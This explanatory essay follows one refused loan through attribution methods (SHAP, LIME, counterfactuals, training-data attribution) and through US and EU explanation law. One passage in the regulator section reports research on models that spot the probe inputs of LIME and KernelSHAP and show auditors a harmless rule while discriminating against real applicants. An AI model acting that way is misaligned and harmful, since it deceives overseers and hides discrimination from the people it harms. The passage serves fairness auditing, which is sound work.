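An explanation should stop at the first cause that the person asking can use. A refused applicant usually needs to know which change would have led to approval. An engineer may have to trace the causes back to the training data, and a court may have to trace them to the people who made the decisions. A SHAP or LIME list stops at the model's inputs, which is too early for most of these purposes. It can supply the reasons that US lenders must give refused applicants, but on its own it is unlikely to satisfy EU law.

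### One refused loan at five depths

In the earlier example, a person with no steady job and some missed payments scores 20 under the lender's original formula and needs 50 for approval, so the lender refuses the loan. An explanation of the refusal can stop at any of five depths.

| Depth | Question | Method | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input values | Which entries lowered the score, compared with whom? | Attribution | Whether the entries are true |
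| Response to changed inputs | What would have led to approval? | Direct querying, counterfactual explanation | Whether the applicant can make the change |
| Internal computation | By what steps did the model reach the score? | Attribution graph | Why the model learned those steps |
| Training data | Which past loans shaped the score? | Training-data attribution | Loans the lender never made |
| People's decisions | Who chose the data, the features and the pass mark, and why? | Documentation and audit | Whatever nobody recorded |

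The applicant can use SHAP's attributions relative to approved applicants, −10 for the lack of a job and −35 for the missed payments, to decide which entries to check first. If the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, the trace can stop there, because the lender can correct the record and score the applicant again. But SHAP gives a false entry the same attribution as a true one, so someone has to check the form against the facts.

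A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, usually the smallest such change. Software looks for the altered form x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 50

where x is the applicant's form, f is the model and d measures how much the two forms differ. Since a clean record alone would give this applicant 50 points and a job alone only 30, the lender can say, "We would have approved you if you had no missed payments." If the pass mark were 30, either change would be enough, and someone would have to choose which to report. Someone also has to define d, for instance by deciding whether $200 more income is a bigger change than an extra year in the same job. The search can also suggest the impossible. Nobody can undo a missed payment, although they may be able to wait until it drops off their record.

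The lender's formula is short enough to understand by reading it, but a neural network would require an attribution graph. Suppose a network scores applicants from their bank statements, and a graph shows that pharmacy bills, a bus pass and a pension payment all feed one component that lowers the score. The network would be using something close to age, although no entry states the applicant's age. A SHAP list might show only three small, seemingly unrelated attributions. The graph can't show why the network learned to do this, and it leaves out everything below the pruning threshold.

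Training-data attribution gives each past loan a number for its influence on the score. Suppose each score is the percentage of similar past borrowers who repaid. The lender has records of ten borrowers with no job and missed payments, of whom two repaid, so the score is 20. Without one of the eight defaults, the score would be 2 out of 9, or about 22%, so that default's influence is about −2 points. Retraining a large model without each record in turn would take far too long, so software usually estimates these effects.

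Suppose that one branch recorded six of those eight defaults by mistake. Removing all six leaves two repaid loans out of four, a score of 50, and the applicant would get the loan. Adding up the six records' separate influences gives an estimate of only about 33. If the six borrowers had repaid and the lender corrected the records, the score would be 80. A fault that affects many records can therefore look minor when each record is examined separately. Since the lender has no repayment records for people it refused, this method can't show whether it was wrong about them.

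Someone at the lender chose the pass mark of 50, which isn't in the formula or the training data. With a pass mark of 20, the same applicant would have got the loan. Attribution explains the score of 20, but the applicant asked why the lender refused the loan. Martens and colleagues point out that AI systems usually surround a model with further rules, such as lists of people to reject. To learn about these, an auditor has to read the lender's documents and interview its staff.

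### The applicant

Someone who wants to contest the decision should start with the input values, since a wrong entry is easy to prove and correct. Someone who wants a different outcome needs a counterfactual explanation. The impossibility theorems show that they can't reliably use an attribution to work out even whether to raise or lower a feature.

Stopping at the attributions could harm this applicant. The list includes the lack of a job, so the applicant might spend months finding one, apply again with a score of 30 and be refused again. Martens and colleagues give a similar example, in which a rejected applicant receives a list of 100 important features when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

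Tracing the causes too far back can also do harm. A lender could explain a refusal by saying that people with similar records have often defaulted, and that many of them lost their jobs in a recession. This may be true, but the applicant could take the refusal as final and never notice that the missed payments on their record belong to someone else.

Counterfactual explanations also have a weakness, because the lender chooses which one to give. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, a bank tells a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, but not that it would have approved the same application from a man. The explanation is true, so she has no reason to doubt it. An applicant who suspects discrimination therefore needs someone who can query the model independently.

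Banks also have a reason to be vague. Martens and colleagues note that telling an applicant they needed an income above $3,000 reveals the bank's threshold. Where the rule is hard to game, the applicant's interest in knowing the number seems stronger than the bank's reason to withhold it, because the applicant can't plan without it.

### The engineer

An engineer should trace a decision back to the point where a repair would fix all similar cases. Raising this applicant's score by hand would leave the six false defaults in the data, and the next applicant with no job and missed payments would also score 20. Here the engineer should trace the error to the training data, and preferably to the branch's recording practice, or the same error will return when the lender retrains the model.

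Stopping an explanation too early can lead to the wrong fix. The medical model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because they had received aggressive care. An engineer who saw only the attribution and deleted the asthma column might find that the model now relied on inhaler prescriptions, because the data would still reflect the effects of that care.

A deeper trace isn't always better. If the software that prepares the forms misreads payment dates, the engineer can find the fault by checking the inputs. The error would remain if the engineer spent a month on attribution graphs instead.

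Engineers can also test whether an explanation method would find the kind of fault they're looking for. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a test for text classifiers in which researchers plant misleading words in the training data, confirm that the model relies on them, and check whether the method ranks them near the top. A lender could do the same with a meaningless code on its forms. If SHAP or LIME misses the planted fault, a clean result on the real model is only weak evidence that the model has no such fault.

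### The regulator

How far back a regulator should trace the causes of a decision depends on what the law counts as discrimination. If the law only forbids treating people differently because of their sex, the regulator can change the entry for sex on real applications and see whether the scores change. This test can't detect whether the model uses other inputs as stand-ins for sex.

Under the lender's formula, everyone with a clean record scores at least 50, and nobody else does. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have clean records. The lender will approve 60 men and 40 women. Sex isn't in the formula, so changing it doesn't change the score, and interventional SHAP gives it zero. The gap appears only when the regulator compares approval rates. To judge whether the lender could have avoided the gap, the regulator has to examine people's decisions, such as why the lender chose these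 two features and whether it could have chosen a formula that predicts repayment as well with a smaller gap.

SHAP and LIME are especially unsafe when a lender has something to hide. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how researchers built models that discriminate against real people but look innocent when explained by LIME and KernelSHAP. Such a model can detect the unrealistic inputs that both methods use and score them by a harmless rule, while scoring real applicants by a discriminatory one. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. Comparing the model's decisions about real applicants avoids this problem.

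The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that fair-housing groups and others sued in May. In October, the National Consumer Law Center announced a second lawsuit, in which it represents the plaintiffs (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

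The amended rule gives a regulator enforcing Regulation B less reason to look beyond how the model treats each applicant. This changes where the explanation should stop for legal purposes, even though the lender's approval rates of 60 and 40 would be the same before and after July.

A regulator can also trace causes too far back. Suppose it attributes the gap in payment records to women's lower wages and concludes that the labour market is responsible. Wages may well be a cause, but the lender still chose to use payment records, and that is the decision the regulator can do something about.

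### The court

A court that assigns liability needs to establish that a fault led to the refusal and that someone was responsible for it. In the case of the six false defaults, recalculating the score with corrected records gives 80, so the applicant would have got the loan without the error. The court then has to trace the causes further back, to who made the false entries, who should have checked them, and whether those people had the time and authority to do so. This corresponds to Rasmussen's aim of allocating responsibility.

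If a court stopped tracing the causes of a loan refusal at the model, it would find nobody to hold responsible. If it stopped at the loan officer who signed the refusal, it might blame someone who had no access to the training data and no power to override the score. If it went back to the economic conditions that led the lender to cut its checking staff, it could spread responsibility so widely that the applicant received no compensation.

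SHAP can help show that missed payments counted heavily against the applicant, but it can't help show that the records which led the model to weigh them so heavily were false, or that anyone was negligent.

### US adverse-action notices

US lenders must tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The purpose is partly practical. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history from 1976 that gives examples of useful reasons, such as an applicant's short residence in the area or recent change of employment.

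The official commentary on the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is precise about where the explanation may stop:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one.
- The lender must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if its connection with repayment is unclear.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
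- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

A notice can therefore be lawful without telling the applicant which way to change anything. But it has to do more than say that the lender used a credit report. If the lender refused the loan because the report showed unpaid debts, the notice has to name the debts.

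The commentary accepts different ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and give the largest shortfalls as the reasons. For a scorecard that only adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are the negative attributions that interventional SHAP would give with the same group as the baseline. For the lender's formula, SHAP also divides the joint bonus.

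| Comparison group | Average score | SHAP: no steady job | SHAP: missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 50 | 0 | −30 |
| All four kinds of applicant, in equal numbers | 45 | −7.5 | −17.5 |

The applicants who just passed also have no job, so comparing the rejected applicant with them leaves the missed payments as the only reason. Under the other comparison, the lack of a job is also a reason. Two lenders using the same formula could therefore send the same applicant different notices while both following the commentary.

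An exact interventional SHAP list could therefore provide the reasons for a notice, once someone has put the feature names into plain words. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar. Conditional SHAP is a poor choice because it can credit a feature the model never uses. A list based on too few samples is also risky. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, two runs for the same German applicant gave entirely different top three features, and a lender can't honestly present both lists as the principal reasons. LIME has the same problem. Its surrogate may also fit the model badly, so a lender would have to check LIME's list against the model before relying on it.

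SHAP can also explain the wrong part of the process. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons in the notice must come from what the officer reviewed. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the notice must name it.

CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders using AI still have to give specific principal reasons for adverse action, however complex the model. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, as NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) records, but the withdrawal didn't remove the duty in Regulation B. The main changes that Cooley lists for 2026 don't concern adverse action notices.

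### The EU rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not to simply hand over a complex formula.

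The judgment also requires a company that wants to protect a trade secret to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

For the refused loan, a list reading "job −10, payments −35" would probably not be enough, because it doesn't show what decision different data would have led to. Martens and colleagues use a SHAP explanation given to a lay applicant as their example of an incoherent explanation. A counterfactual explanation comes much closer to what the court described. LIME's weights are averages over many altered copies of the data, so they don't reliably predict the result of one change, even though they look like the effects of such changes.

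The EU's AI Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems the right to ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). These must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

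A SHAP or LIME list could help describe the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't describe the system's role. The applicant would also need to know whether the score alone decided the outcome, what the pass mark was and whether an employee could overrule the score. Article 86 therefore requires some information about people's decisions as well as the model's inputs.

It is less clear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 yet. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026.

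However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, these provisions would exempt a private lender's current scoring system until at least December 2027, and for longer if the lender leaves it unchanged. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. For now, a refused applicant has a stronger case under the data protection rules if the decision was automated.

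### What an explanation should disclose

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions, because every attribution method depends on assumptions. SHAP's main assumptions are the baseline and the value function, while LIME's include how the software alters the case. The checklist also covers evaluation. The survey recommends several tests of quality, because a method that ranks highest on one test often ranks lowest on another.

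The survey sensibly argues that attributions should change when the baseline changes, since the comparison has changed. The mistake is to leave the baseline out of the report or to present one set of attributions as the only possible one.

These details also help resolve disagreements. Suppose a consumer group's LIME list contradicts the lender's SHAP list. Following the survey's advice, the two sides should first check that both lists explain the same output using the same features. They should then compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and rerun each method with more samples.

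An explanation of a decision should also state what it covers, the rule for where to stop tracing causes, and the reason for stopping there. For the refused loan, a full disclosure could look like this.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Output explained | A score of 20, with a pass mark of 50 |
| Method | Exact interventional SHAP, followed by direct queries |
| Baseline | Applicants who just passed, with a score of 50 |
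| Boundary | The formula counts as the model, and the job and payment record as its inputs |
| Stop-rule | End at the first change that would have led to approval |
| Reason for stopping | The applicant asked how to get the loan, and knowing the earlier causes wouldn't help with that |

The applicant doesn't need to see all of this. A letter could say that the lender refused the loan because of missed payments and would have approved it without them, and explain how to correct a mistake in the record. The lender should keep the full disclosure, the version of the model and its training data so that an auditor or a court can continue the trace from where the letter stopped.
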